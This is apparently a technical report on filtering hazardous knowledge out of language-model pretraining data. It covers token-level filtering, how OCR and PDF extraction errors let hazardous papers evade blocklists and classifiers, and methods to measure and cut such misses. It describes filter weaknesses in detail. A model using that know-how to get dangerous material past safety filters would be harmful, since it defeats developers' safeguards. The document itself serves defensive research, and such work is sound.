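Both versions need a classifier that labels individual tokens. Rathi and Radford created its training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into recognisable features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, using the words on both sides of each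 token.

Token filtering worked better than removing whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, it reduced biology ability less. At the largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-removal model with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, and as well as the document-filtered model with about 1/30. Fine-tuning also took nearly nine times as much text to restore the lost ability after token removal as after document filtering.

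In principle, token-level filtering suits a long paper with one sensitive passage well. If a 9,600-token paper contains 300 sensitive tokens, a document filter either keeps them all or discards the 9,300 harmless tokens too. A token filter that catches 90% of sensitive tokens and wrongly removes 1% of the others would discard 270 sensitive tokens and 93 harmless ones. The paper would also remain available for long-context training, which depends heavily on PDFs.

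The 30 sensitive tokens left over could still matter if they include a key quantity. The paper may also repeat the information elsewhere, such as in a caption or the discussion of the results. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective when the error rate was already low. Lowering the threshold compensated for a weak classifier but somewhat reduced the model's other abilities.

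They trained their models on educational web pages, not long PDFs, and medicine is a much broader subject than a particular hazardous technique. Their final classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages but 0.856 on a mixture that was about three-quarters academic papers. This suggests papers may be harder to label, although the mixture also differed in other ways.

Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Developers could therefore start from existing collections of labelled papers, such as those released with WMDP-Bio, without marking every sensitive word by hand.

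Tables would probably be the hardest part. In the scrambled bread table, a token classifier has to label "230" as part of a recipe or not, but the heading that would make this clear, "Oven", is eight words earlier and separated from its unit.

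## What models learn from badly extracted text

A document that gets past a hazard filter does harm only if the model learns something from it. Heavily damaged text that a filter can't recognise is usually also too garbled to teach a model anything, so missing it hardly matters. Missing readable prose in which OCR has spoiled a few key terms matters more, because the filter may depend on those terms while the model can learn from the surrounding text.

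### Heavy and light damage

In *Scrambled text*, Bourne (2024) simulated OCR errors with a program that had learned typical misreadings from digitised newspapers. One test sentence compares the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned in the 19th century, with a Jacquard loom. The table shows what happened to two terms in that sentence.

| Characters wrong | "Analytical Engine" | "Jacquard-loom" |
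|---|---|---|
| 9% | Analytical Engine | Jacquard-lom |
| 20% | Analyticel Engrte | J acquard-loofweves |
| 47% | A natlyeicil Ea-gire | Jtcnad-loom |
| 62% | k.nal riclI-En-ggn | oJsciaa.rdloo-ml |

With 9% of characters wrong, an exact search for "Jacquard-loom" fails, but the sentence is still easy to follow. At 20%, both searches fail, but a patient reader can still work out the comparison. At 62%, there is almost nothing left to learn. A blocklist can therefore fail at error rates far below those that make the text uninformative.

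Unlike a keyword search, a language model can also use context and what it learned from clean text to interpret a misspelled word. If it has learned what fermentation is, it can probably make sense of "ferrnentation" in a paragraph about yeast and sugar.

Real scans include both kinds of damage. Kocur could not correct nine of the 20 sampled Polish passages, but only 0.68% of characters were wrong in the rest.

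Developers often try to remove the worst text, which leaves the lighter damage in the corpus. Kumaresan and colleagues built a score for garbled Tamil and checked it by reading 40 documents. Of the 20 it flagged, 12 were garbled. But three of ten OCR documents it passed were two-column pages with interleaved lines. Their words were intact, so the score could not detect the problem.

The objection holds up well for completely meaningless text. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-sized models on web text mixed with random tokens. Even when random tokens made up 20% of the data, the models' prediction error on clean text rose by only about 1%. The model trained with 5% noise also improved very slowly at predicting the noise itself. This experiment covers only the extreme case, though, because a bad scan usually has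 some readable words.

### Training experiments on OCR text

In an early comparison, Todorov and Colavizza (*An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, 2022) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on OCR text and the other on a human-checked version of the same documents. The OCR text had an average character error rate of 6.4% for French, 7.5% for English, 24.0% for German and 28.6% for Dutch.

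The models represented each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways had similar lists. Todorov and Colavizza checked whether a word had the same nearest neighbours in both models of a pair. The neighbours matched less often as OCR quality fell. The decline was generally smaller for simple methods such as Word2Vec than for BERT, which is closer in design to current language models.

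These results are weak evidence about today's large models. The largest collection had under 16 million characters, far less text than a few hundred novels contain. The comparison also excluded words that occurred fewer than five times in either version, so it would miss a rare technical term that OCR had damaged. And a difference in how two models arrange words doesn't show that one has learned fewer facts.

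Poznanski and colleagues ran a more relevant test in 2025, using academic PDFs. They took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had finished its main training and trained it further on 50 billion tokens from peS2o, the collection of papers extracted with GROBID. They then repeated the run with text that olmOCR had extracted from the same PDFs.

| Test | GROBID text | olmOCR text |
|---|---|---|
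| MMLU (57 subjects) | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.4 | 29.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 57.4 | 62.6 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 58.3 | 58.0 |
| Average | 53.9 | 55.2 |

Better extraction raised the average score by 1.3 points, and about 70% of the total gain came from HellaSwag. Scores on MMLU and Natural Questions, the two tests that depend most on factual knowledge, barely changed. Ordinary PDF parsing errors therefore seem to have little effect on how much knowledge a model learns, so they would do little to stop it learning from a hazardous paper that the filter missed. This is weak evidence about specialist methods, because the model had already learned a great deal and the tests cover general subjects.

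Old scans do much more damage. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same historical texts. With the same compute, models trained on conventional OCR text achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the OCR text with simple search-and-replace patterns raised this to about 70%.

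The sample page that Levine and colleagues show, from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, is badly garbled, with "emerald" turned into "e^merald" and stray symbols inside many other words. The 30% figure for text from such systems is a serious loss for a developer who wants a capable model, but it is far too high for one who relies on garbling to keep dangerous knowledge out. As a rough guide, a raw OCR document that the filter misses might teach a model about a third as much as a clean one, although general tests may not reflect how well a model learns a particular procedure.

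### Errors that models reproduce

Models can also learn the extraction errors themselves. The best-known case is the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". According to Retraction Watch, Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, speculated that an AI model had picked it up from a badly digitised article.

Snoswell and colleagues tested this by asking models to complete snippets from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error. The 17 most likely completions from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

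The team concluded that the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. Kevin Witzenberger, one of the researchers, explained in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that the team also used the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 to help date the phrase's arrival.

The tests don't prove that a model learned the phrase from a scan. Two papers published in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 came out in 2020, used the phrase in their English captions and abstracts, probably because of the translation error. Web crawls collect abstracts far more often than PDFs, so those papers are at least as plausible a source. Either way, only a handful of documents from before 2020 are known to contain the phrase, which suggests that a model can learn a rare string of words at least well enough to repeat it when the prompt closely matches the source.

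Other artefacts are easier to learn because they are common. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produces "Digitized by Google", a line the scanning project added to its files. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' names to keep such text out of their own model.

An error that produces a plausible fact is harder to notice. In a 19th-century Polish encyclopedia, OCR turned the year 1289 into 1989. Kocur was trying to exclude text written after 1918 and had to allow for such misreadings. Documents with several impossible dates but old-fashioned spelling therefore went onto a review list and stayed in the corpus with their wrong dates. A model trained on them could learn that a medieval event took place in 1989.

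OCR errors in a technical procedure give some accidental protection. If OCR changes an oven temperature from 230 °C to 130 °C, a model that learns the recipe from that page alone will give the wrong temperature. But most of the other steps may be correct, and a reader with some baking experience would notice the mistake.

### Correction after filtering

Developers who use scanned text have good reason to repair it, since even simple cleaning more than doubled performance in Levine and colleagues' experiments. But repair also removes the errors that kept the filter from catching a document, so the filter has to run after the repair.

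Language models are good at correcting OCR errors. Bourne fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on artificial newspaper articles with simulated errors, which lowered its character error rate by 55%. Bourne also notes that language models removed more than 60% of OCR errors in earlier work.

A 60% reduction in character errors would help a blocklist miss far fewer documents. In the earlier example of a 20-character term that occurs three times, the filter misses 33% of documents when 2.4% of characters are wrong at random. Correction would lower the error rate to 0.96%, and the filter would then miss only 8%. Running the filter after correction would therefore catch about three-quarters of the documents it misses when it runs first.

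Correcting OCR errors helps with other kinds of detection too. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could find Latin passages in 18th-century books. Models given only text scored more than 14 points lower on raw OCR than on text corrected by another language model.

The French company Pleias, which led the work on Common Corpus, released *Post-OCR-Correction* (2024), an early large collection of corrected text. It contains about a billion words from old newspapers and books in French, English, German and Italian. The original OCR often had at least one error in every ten words. In one passage from an 1890 newspaper, the correction recovered the report of a fire from "a.flro broke out" and restored almost all the other words.

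The same passage shows why corrected text also needs checking. The OCR had given the time of the fire as "2M", and the model changed it to 2:30, which may be a guess. Another article, from 1853, came out in French. A volume of about four hundred pages became one of "four and a half hours" with eight pages. Pleias did not recommend using the output directly at that stage.

The announcement describes no content filtering. For Common Corpus itself, Langlais and colleagues report extensive OCR correction and toxicity filtering of the public-domain texts. Toxicity filters generally target abusive language, so a laboratory method written in neutral language would probably pass.

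The 2026 version of Institutional Books makes smaller changes, and its pipeline has no hazard filter. Lowry-Duda and colleagues standardised the character codes, removed duplicate pages, rejoined words split at line ends, and stripped page numbers and repeated headers. To stay close to the source, they left individual OCR mistakes alone and labelled front and back matter, such as title pages and indexes, instead of deleting it.

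Even these modest repairs can change what a blocklist catches, because they restore terms that line breaks had split. If a developer filtered the original release and then trained on the new one, the training data would contain intact copies of some terms that the filter had missed.

Correction does not recover all the information lost to OCR errors. In a test by Piryani and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model answered 513 questions about 83 English passages. Correcting the OCR text improved the answers, but their similarity to the right answers was still 7.28% lower than with error-free text. The model read the passages rather than training on them, but any facts that correction failed to restore would also be missing from training text.

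### When other documents contain the same facts

How much a missed document matters depends on what else the model learns from. O'Brien and colleagues note that proxy knowledge may be most common in scientific papers but can also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions. A damaged scan adds little if the filter leaves clean copies of the same facts in the corpus, because the model will probably learn from those, but it may be the main source left if the filter removes them.

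*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures what a model has learned about an unwanted subject by how many tokens on that subject an ordinary model would need to learn as much. By this measure, each token that a filter misses counts as one token. The paper's method, SGTM, tries to confine the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that developers can remove. In one experiment, a model trained with SGTM on 144 million unlabelled tokens about the subject learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or about 0.7% as many. It is an open question whether knowledge from badly damaged text would end up in the removable part as reliably.

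We can apply the same way of counting to ordinary filtering, using Levine and colleagues' 30%. Suppose 100 documents explain a technique for brewing kombucha. Suppose also that the filter catches 98% of the clean ones and 60% of the damaged scans, and that a model learns 30% as much from a damaged scan as from a clean document.

| Documents on the technique | Clean-document equivalents before filtering | After filtering | Share left |
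|---|---|---|---|
| 80 clean, 20 damaged | 86 | 4.0 | 5% |
| 100 damaged | 30 | 12 | 40% |

In the first case, the filter leaves an average of 1.6 clean documents and 8 damaged ones. The scans are only a fifth of the original documents but provide 60% of what the model can still learn, although that total is small. In the second case, the filter removes far less of the available knowledge because every source belongs to the group it handles badly. The recall figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a filter is worse at finding scans than clean text.

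Levine and colleagues used a classifier based on short runs of words to remove documents from after 1930, but their model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. It could have learned these facts from misdated documents or from modern introductions to old books, so they aren't evidence that OCR errors caused the filter to miss documents. These are also some of the most widely reported facts of the 20th century, and even a small share of missed documents could mention them many times. A model would learn a laboratory method described in a single old paper much less well, unless the developer repeated that paper in training.

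Other copies also affect whether a model learns the correct details. Several independent scans of the same recipe will probably have errors in different places, so the right oven temperature will be the most common one. Copies of a single scan all repeat the same mistake. Kocur found that the same Google scan had sometimes been uploaded three times, and removed such duplicates before training. If the only source is one damaged scan, a model may learn the method from it but has no other text to learn the correct temperature from.

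## How to measure and reduce a filter's misses on PDF text

Researchers could measure how many papers a hazard filter misses because of extraction errors by running it on the publisher's clean text of each paper and on text extracted from the PDF in several ways. Because the paper is the same, any difference in the filter's results comes from the extraction.

### A test with paired versions

In *AdaParse*, Siebenschuh, Hippe and colleagues (2025) compared text extraction programs on about 25,000 papers from six sources, including bioRxiv, BMC and MDPI, using the text of the web versions as the correct answer. They did not run a hazard filter, but their method would need little change to measure a filter's misses.

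The hazardous group could come from the proxy papers released with WMDP-Bio, excluding any used to build the filter. The *Deep Ignorance* test set alone contained roughly 2,400 original proxy papers. PubMed Central offers many biomedical papers both as web pages and as PDFs. The general biology papers in the WMDP-Bio release could be the harmless group and would show whether extraction errors also cause false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues have released their code, and the extraction programs below are free.

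| Version | How to make it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's text | Take it from the web page | The filter's recall without PDF errors |
| Text layer | PyMuPDF | Wrong reading order, broken words |
| Traditional OCR | Tesseract on page images | Misread letters |
| Vision-language OCR | olmOCR 2 on page images | Fluent errors, omitted tables |
| Simulated old scan | Blur, tilt and compress the images, then run both kinds of OCR | Poor image quality |

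For each version, the researchers would record the number of blocklist matches, the classifier's score and the filter's final decision. These records would show which stage failed, and a falling score would reveal damage even when the decision stayed the same.

Anyone measuring a filter's misses would also have to check whether the hazardous passage is still in the extracted text. The extraction programs that Siebenschuh and colleagues tested recovered between 81% and 97% of the pages. If a program drops the methods section and the filter then lets the paper through, a model trained on the remaining text can learn little from it that is hazardous.

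Researchers can calculate each version's error rate against the publisher's text and compare the filter's recall at different error rates. But comparing whole documents overstates recognition errors. PyMuPDF copies characters straight from the file, yet its character accuracy on born-digital papers was only 67%. Most of the mismatch probably comes from equations, captions and text in a different order. Comparing a few matching paragraphs from each version would give a more accurate error rate.

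Results should also be reported separately for each document type. *A Comparative Study of PDF Parsing Tools Across Diverse Document Categories* (2024) found scientific documents and patents notably harder to extract than the other four categories it tested. Publication year is a poor substitute for a measured error rate because, as Siebenschuh and colleagues point out, someone may have added a good text layer to an old paper long after publication.

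The main weakness of this design is that papers with clean publisher text are mostly recent, and artificial blur may not resemble fifty-year-old print. A team could check how realistic the simulation is with a small set of old papers that have been both scanned and typed out by hand. A team that does not want to handle proxy papers could run the whole test on a harmless subject such as baking, with a filter built the same way.

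### How many papers the test needs

If a filter misses a share *p* of hazardous papers, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent hazardous papers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 papers, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so if the filter catches all 300, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. A few misses raise that limit.

| Misses in 300 papers | Observed miss rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
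|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist misses about 2% of the documents it should catch even when their text is clean, so with flawless extraction it would still have only about one chance in 400 of catching every paper in a 300-paper test. Researchers can isolate the effect of extraction by testing the filter on PDF versions of 300 papers that it catches in clean text. If it catches all 300, extraction errors make it miss less than about 1% of the papers it would otherwise catch.

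The extraction methods can all be tested on the same papers, but each document type needs its own 300 papers, so four types need 1,200. Showing that a miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 papers. These numbers assume that papers are independent. OCR errors cluster in bad volumes, so 300 papers from ten scanned volumes are much weaker evidence than 300 from different volumes.

Hazardous papers are too rare to collect by sampling the corpus at random, although a random sample would be more realistic. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, reviewers would have to label about 3 million documents to find 300 hazardous ones, which would take 100,000 hours at two minutes per document.

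Misses are even rarer. If a filter with 98% recall removes 8% of this corpus, about one in 460,000 of the remaining documents is hazardous. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of the remaining documents has a 98% chance of finding no hazardous ones. If recall were only 50%, that chance would still be 58%, so finding none is little evidence that the filter works.

Reviewers can find more misses by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among biology PDFs with a single blocklist term or a classifier score just below the threshold. To estimate the overall miss rate, they then have to give less weight to finds from the groups they sampled more heavily. Developers could also test the whole pipeline, including cleaning and deduplication, by planting damaged versions of the test papers in a trial copy of the corpus and counting how many remain at the end.

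### Carrying a verdict from a clean copy to a scan

Normalisation and training on simulated noise make a filter more tolerant of light damage. When the damage is too heavy for these methods, another copy of the paper may still be readable. A developer can group duplicates before deleting any, run the filter on every copy, and remove the whole group if the filter flags one. If the filter passes a clean copy, the developer can also use that result to overrule a false alarm caused by garbled text in the scan.

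The easiest way to match copies is by DOI, a permanent identifier for published papers. This takes almost no compute, and OCR errors do not affect a DOI taken from a catalogue. But *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) notes that some documents have several DOIs, and Khan, Underwood and colleagues warn in *LSHBloom* (2024) that web documents often have missing or unreliable metadata. Both papers therefore compare the text itself, using MinHash or a variant of it.

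Damaged text also interferes with this comparison. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* measures similarity by comparing runs of five words and uses a threshold of 85%. If one copy is perfect and the other has randomly placed errors, they reach 85% only when fewer than about 1.7% of the words are wrong. The median document in the Polish collection had almost that much visible damage. Kocur adds that this kind of matching cannot connect a clean, modernised transcription with a scan of an edition in older spelling.

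In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) tested de-duplication methods on scanned newspaper articles, many of which local papers had reprinted from news agencies. In their test set, 19% of duplicate pairs shared no run of ten words, partly because editors had shortened some copies. They scored each method by how well its groups of duplicates matched those made by human reviewers, with 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. A hashing method similar to MinHash scored 73.7. A neural network that represents each article as a list of numbers scored 91.5, and adding a second network to check the closest matches raised the score to 93.7. *RETSim* (2023) describes a smaller neural model trained to recognise near-duplicates despite typos.

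The first network took less than 12 hours to process 10 million articles on one GPU. At that rate, the 475 million documents in FinePDFs would take about 560 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of what O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run used. But the network processes only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it would miss a paper in the middle of a scanned volume.

Groups of duplicates can also grow too large. Deduplication programs often put A, B and C in one group if A matches B and B matches C, even if A and C are unrelated. Kumaresan and colleagues found a group of 259,644 documents linked by boilerplate from news sites. One hazardous document would get the whole group flagged, so a label should be copied only between documents that match directly.

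None of this helps when the scan is the only copy in the corpus, which is probably common for old papers. A developer can catch some of these scans by matching them against a reference collection of known hazardous papers that is kept out of the training data.

### Using journal and subject labels

A library catalogue can identify a paper's journal and subject even if its text is unreadable. The developer could then lower the filter's threshold for papers from virology journals, for example. This takes very little work if the catalogue data exists. Otherwise, a small model can infer the subject from the text. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, a half-billion-parameter model labelled every document by field, type and quality. Garbled text can mislead such a model, but a broad subject is usually easier to identify in garbled text than a specific technique.

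Subject labels are too coarse to decide what to remove. Deleting every virology paper would discard vaccine research, and a hazardous method could still appear in a general journal. Siebenschuh and colleagues also found that a paper's listed category is a weak indicator of its contents. The labels are more useful for choosing which papers get a check that takes more compute, and token-level filtering could keep the harmless parts of papers that fail.

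### Scoring the quality of extracted text

An OCR-quality scorer estimates how damaged a text is without a correct version to compare it with. A developer can use it to find documents the hazard filter is likely to misjudge. Existing scorers use very different methods.

| Scorer | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FinePDFs grader | A small model imitates a large model's grades | One garbled string is enough for the lowest grade |
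| OCRoscope | Language detection on runs of seven words | Less accurate when errors are few |
| OCRerrcr | A 400-million-parameter model marks individual errors | Slow on very large corpora |
| Tamil garble score | Comparison with a modern vocabulary | Flags old words and misses interleaved columns |

To build its grader, Hugging Face had a 235-billion-parameter model grade about 300,000 extracts on the four-level scale, then trained a much smaller model on the results. An extract gets a 0 if it contains any garbage, even if 90% of it reads perfectly. Grade 1 is for text with no garbage but serious formatting problems, such as unreadable formulas or malformed tables. A thesis with one garbled line and a file of pure noise both get a 0, so the grade can be used to find doubtful text but not to estimate how much a model could learn from it.

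OCRoscope, from Langlais and colleagues, relies on language detectors tolerating errors in long texts but not in short ones. It identifies the language of the whole document, then of each run of seven words, and counts the runs whose language differs from the document's. In a passage from a French newspaper of 1793, 41% of the runs did not match, giving a quality score of 59%. The French National Library's estimate for the full document was 85%. Lists of species names or chemical codes might also fail to match, which would make a clean technical paper look damaged.

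OCRerrcr, from the same team, is more accurate when errors are few. In a sample sentence, it correctly marked "cer", "irom" and "tho". None of these is an ordinary English word, so the example does not show how well the model detects errors that form real words, such as "rice" for "rye".

Kumaresan and colleagues based their garble score on the vocabulary of modern web text. It flagged 29% of a collection of readable classical Tamil texts because it treated old words as damage. It also failed to flag the two-column pages with interleaved lines. The team then applied the score only to books and OCR output, with a stricter threshold. A scorer built on everyday English could make the same mistake with laboratory vocabulary.

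OCR programs' confidence scores are another possible signal, but their reliability varies by program. *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2024) compared six systems on receipts, forms and other administrative documents. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 1 to 4 percentage points for the three commercial systems, but 10 to 23 points for EasyOCR and PaddleOCR. A developer therefore has to set a separate confidence cut-off for each program.

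### Sending poor extractions to a stronger reader

Once a scorer has found the doubtful documents, the developer can extract their text again with a better program and run the hazard filter on the result. Kumaresan and colleagues did the first step, re-extraction, with 358 damaged library books. They chose an OCR service whose output on damaged scans averaged a garble score of 0.23, compared with 0.91 for their existing text.

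Siebenschuh and colleagues built a system that chooses a PDF parser for each document. It extracts the text layer with PyMuPDF, then uses a small language model to predict whether Nougat, a much slower vision model, would do better. The system sent at most 5% of documents to Nougat and ran 17 times as fast as Nougat alone.

The gain in quality was tiny, however. On BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words match the correct text, the system scored 52.1 on born-digital papers and PyMuPDF alone scored 51.9. When the team replaced 15% of the text layers with the output of Tesseract or GROBID, the system scored 42.4 and PyMuPDF scored 42.0. The system could send only 5% of files to Nougat, so it could have sent no more than a third of the altered ones.

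That limit reflected the cost of GPU time, and OCR has since become much cheaper. If 10% of a collection of 100 million PDFs have doubtful text and those files average ten pages each, transcribing their 100 million pages again would cost less than $10,000 at the lowest price in van Strien's 2026 test.

A stronger reader may still fail on faint print or replace it with a plausible guess. Developers can reduce this risk by running the filter on both transcriptions and removing the document if either is flagged. If the filter missed 10% of hazardous papers in each set of transcriptions, and the misses were independent, it would miss only 1% in both. In practice the combined miss rate will usually be higher, because the same illegible pages will often cause both misses.

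### Judging page images directly

A vision-language model could also judge the page image without transcribing it. It would have the original layout, including the columns and table headings that extraction often scrambles. It should also cost less per page than transcription by a model of the same size, because it would write only a short verdict instead of a full page of text.

No published hazard filter appears to work this way. The closest example is the blank-page check in FinePDFs, which Hugging Face ran only on suspicious pages to save compute. Recognising a hazardous method is much harder than recognising a blank page.

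Very small type and faded print would cause trouble here too, and a page judged on its own may not show what a table is for. It might be safest to use this method as a second opinion on doubtful scans about sensitive subjects. If the image and the extracted text give different verdicts, a person or a larger model can check the page.

### Filtering again after every change

The developer has to record which version of a text the filter checked, because a changed text must be checked again. Kocur kept a similar record for quality rules. When a rule was tightened, Kocur's software reapplied it to all the stored text. The software also logged each rejection with the settings that caused it, so that when a rule was loosened, it reconsidered the documents the stricter version had excluded.

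A hazard filter's log should record approvals as well as rejections. Each entry could hold the extractor and filter versions and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. Correcting or re-extracting the text changes the hash and cancels the approval. The log takes little storage.

Corrected text needs to be filtered again even when the original was unreadable. Langlais and colleagues warn that OCRonos, their correction model, may rewrite badly damaged passages instead of restoring them. The new version could contain technical terms that were not in the OCR text, or even on the page. Filtering again will not help if the corrected text is still too damaged to judge, or if a model has already trained on a paper the filter missed.

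### The cost of discarding doubtful text

A developer could skip these repairs and discard every document with doubtful text, but this would also remove much sound science. Hugging Face's strictest OCR-quality cut would have removed 64.2% of its data, yet models trained on the rest scored almost the same as models trained without the cut.

Discarding PDFs with doubtful text would also be an inefficient way to remove hazards. Suppose a million PDFs include 100 hazardous ones, and hazardous papers are as likely as any others to have doubtful text. The cut would discard 642,000 documents to remove 64 hazardous ones, or about 10,000 harmless documents for each. If subject labels could narrow the search to 3% of the collection without losing any hazardous papers, the cut would still remove 64 of them but discard only about 19,000 documents.

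Quality rules can also be wrong about most of what they reject. Kumaresan and colleagues read 41 of the passages that one of their rules had rejected and found 37 usable. The rule had seemed safe because it rarely flagged clean text. Another of their rules dropped 1,462 works for containing too little Tamil. Most were illustrated books, and 506 of them had more than 50,000 Tamil characters each.

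Reference works are at particular risk of being discarded because they do not look like ordinary prose. Kocur required common function words to make up at least 3% of each document. Raising the minimum to 5% would have discarded 373 files, including an encyclopedia that Kocur describes as the richest available source on what a 19th-century Pole knew. Scientific handbooks and catalogues of species could fail a similar rule.

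Labelling doubtful text preserves it for later use. Lowry-Duda and colleagues scored each of the 1.39 billion paragraphs in their book collection by how poorly a small language model predicts it, and left users to decide what to exclude. The scoring took months of GPU time, so a very large corpus would need a method that uses less computation. Because a label alone would not keep hazardous text out of training, a developer could hold back the labelled documents until a better extraction is available, then filter them again and return those that pass.
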